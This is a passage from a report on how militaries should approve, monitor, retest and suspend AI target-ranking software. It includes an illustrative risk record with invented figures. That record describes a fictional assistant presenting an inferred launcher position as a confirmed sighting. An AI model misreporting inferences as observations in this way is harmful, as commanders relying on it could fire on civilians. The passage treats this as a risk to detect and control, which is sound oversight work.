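An approval could expire on a fixed date, after a declared change such as a new model, or when monitoring finds that the system's behavior has changed. A program needs all three triggers because a fixed date alone would not catch a new model installed in the second week, and a rule about declared changes would not catch undeclared ones, such as snowfall or changes in the system's stored memory.

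The owner has to monitor the triggers, and needs the authority to restrict the system and the money to retest it. If the owner can only issue a warning, the software will probably stay in use. Commanders can already stop using it on their own authority, but only the official who accepted the risk should be able to extend the approval.

When the evidence no longer supports one use of a system, the owner can often narrow the approval instead of suspending the whole system. If snow makes the ranking unreliable, the software can keep showing sightings on the map without ranking them. Suspension is the safer choice if nobody knows how far the problem extends. In either case, the staff must have practiced working without the functions that are turned off, or losing them could create a new danger.

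Here is a sample record for one risk of a fictional target-ranking assistant. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The assistant stores an inferred launcher position and later presents it as a sighting, so a commander fires at a place where civilians have returned |
| System covered | Version 4.2 with its current model, six listed data feeds and nine listed tools; memory cleared every 24 hours |
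| Permitted use | Ranking targets in open country without snow, for a commander's approval |
| Mitigations | Inferences appear in a different color; each entry links to its original sighting; permission to fire expires after 10 minutes |
| Evidence | 1 wrong approval in 300 trials with six staffs; 95 percent upper bound of 1.6 percent |
| Remaining risk | Catastrophic, probable: high |
| Accepted by | Component acquisition executive, before fielding, with the user representative's written concurrence |
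| Owner after fielding | Program manager, by name and post, with a named deputy |
| Expires | After 90 days, or at the first trigger |
| Triggers | A new model, feed or tool; 10 or more errors in a daily check of 100 entries; any approval to fire at an abandoned position; snow in the area |
| Action at a trigger | The software stops ranking and shows only confirmed sightings; the owner informs every unit within one hour |
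| Renewal | 2,000 stored cases, 60 new trials with staffs, and a fresh signature |
| Not covered | Cybersecurity risk, use in towns, and the commander's decision for a particular mission |

The risk is high because the rating uses the upper bound and again assumes that every wrong approval kills someone.

The renewal row contains the hardest judgment. Even if the 60 new trials produced no errors, they alone would support an upper bound of only about 5 percent on the error rate. To keep the old bound of 1.6 percent, the program must argue that the new version is similar enough for the original 300 trials to count. That argument is reasonable for a new screen layout but much less so for a new language model.

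A 90-day limit is also somewhat arbitrary, and officials may get used to extending it without review. Requiring new evidence for each extension, rather than only a new signature, makes this harder. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how large a change in an agent's behavior should trigger a retest, so early programs will have to choose thresholds cautiously and adjust them.

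### Whether constant retesting is workable

Developers can reasonably object that these rules would make updates impossible. At 20 minutes each, 300 trials take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one staff, so testing would never catch up with a program that released an update every week. Soldiers would keep using software with old faults, as they do when security reviews are slow, and the department would miss its 30-day goal for new models.

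Automated regression tests address much of this objection by running the new version on stored cases to check that the update has not broken something that used to work. Each case needs several runs because an agent can give different answers to the same input. Running 2,000 cases 10 times each, at a minute per run, would take about eight hours on 40 servers. Even with 10 runs, a drop on one case from 9 passes in the old version to 7 in the new one could easily be chance, so testers need to look for patterns across many cases.

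Under the DoD manual, testers should automate as much as possible. But Schmidt and colleagues warn that the advanced automation needed for realistic operational testing is still immature, and that cutting experienced testers before it is ready would leave gaps. Schmidt approved the manual as Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, so he has some stake in the work of human testers. The warning is still sound, because stored cases cannot show how a staff will react to a new kind of mistake.

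Staged fielding provides some of that missing evidence. The program gives the update to one headquarters and monitors it for two weeks before extending it to others. If the staff checks 100 entries a day, it will have 1,400 results. A rise in the error rate from 5 to 8 percent would produce about 112 errors instead of 70, an increase that would be easy to notice. But a fault that affects 1 entry in 5,000 has only about a 24 percent chance of appearing in those results. The first headquarters should also work in varied conditions, since two quiet weeks in open country would reveal little about how the update performs in towns.

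Programs can also match the amount of testing to the size of the change. Richard and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets medical device makers agree on a range of future changes in advance. An army could approve routine retraining of a detector in advance, provided each version finds at least 80 percent of the launchers in a withheld test set and at least 70 percent in every type of terrain. A new language model or permission to use a new tool would need trials with staffs. An urgent security patch could go out the same day, with the ranking switched off until the regression tests finish.
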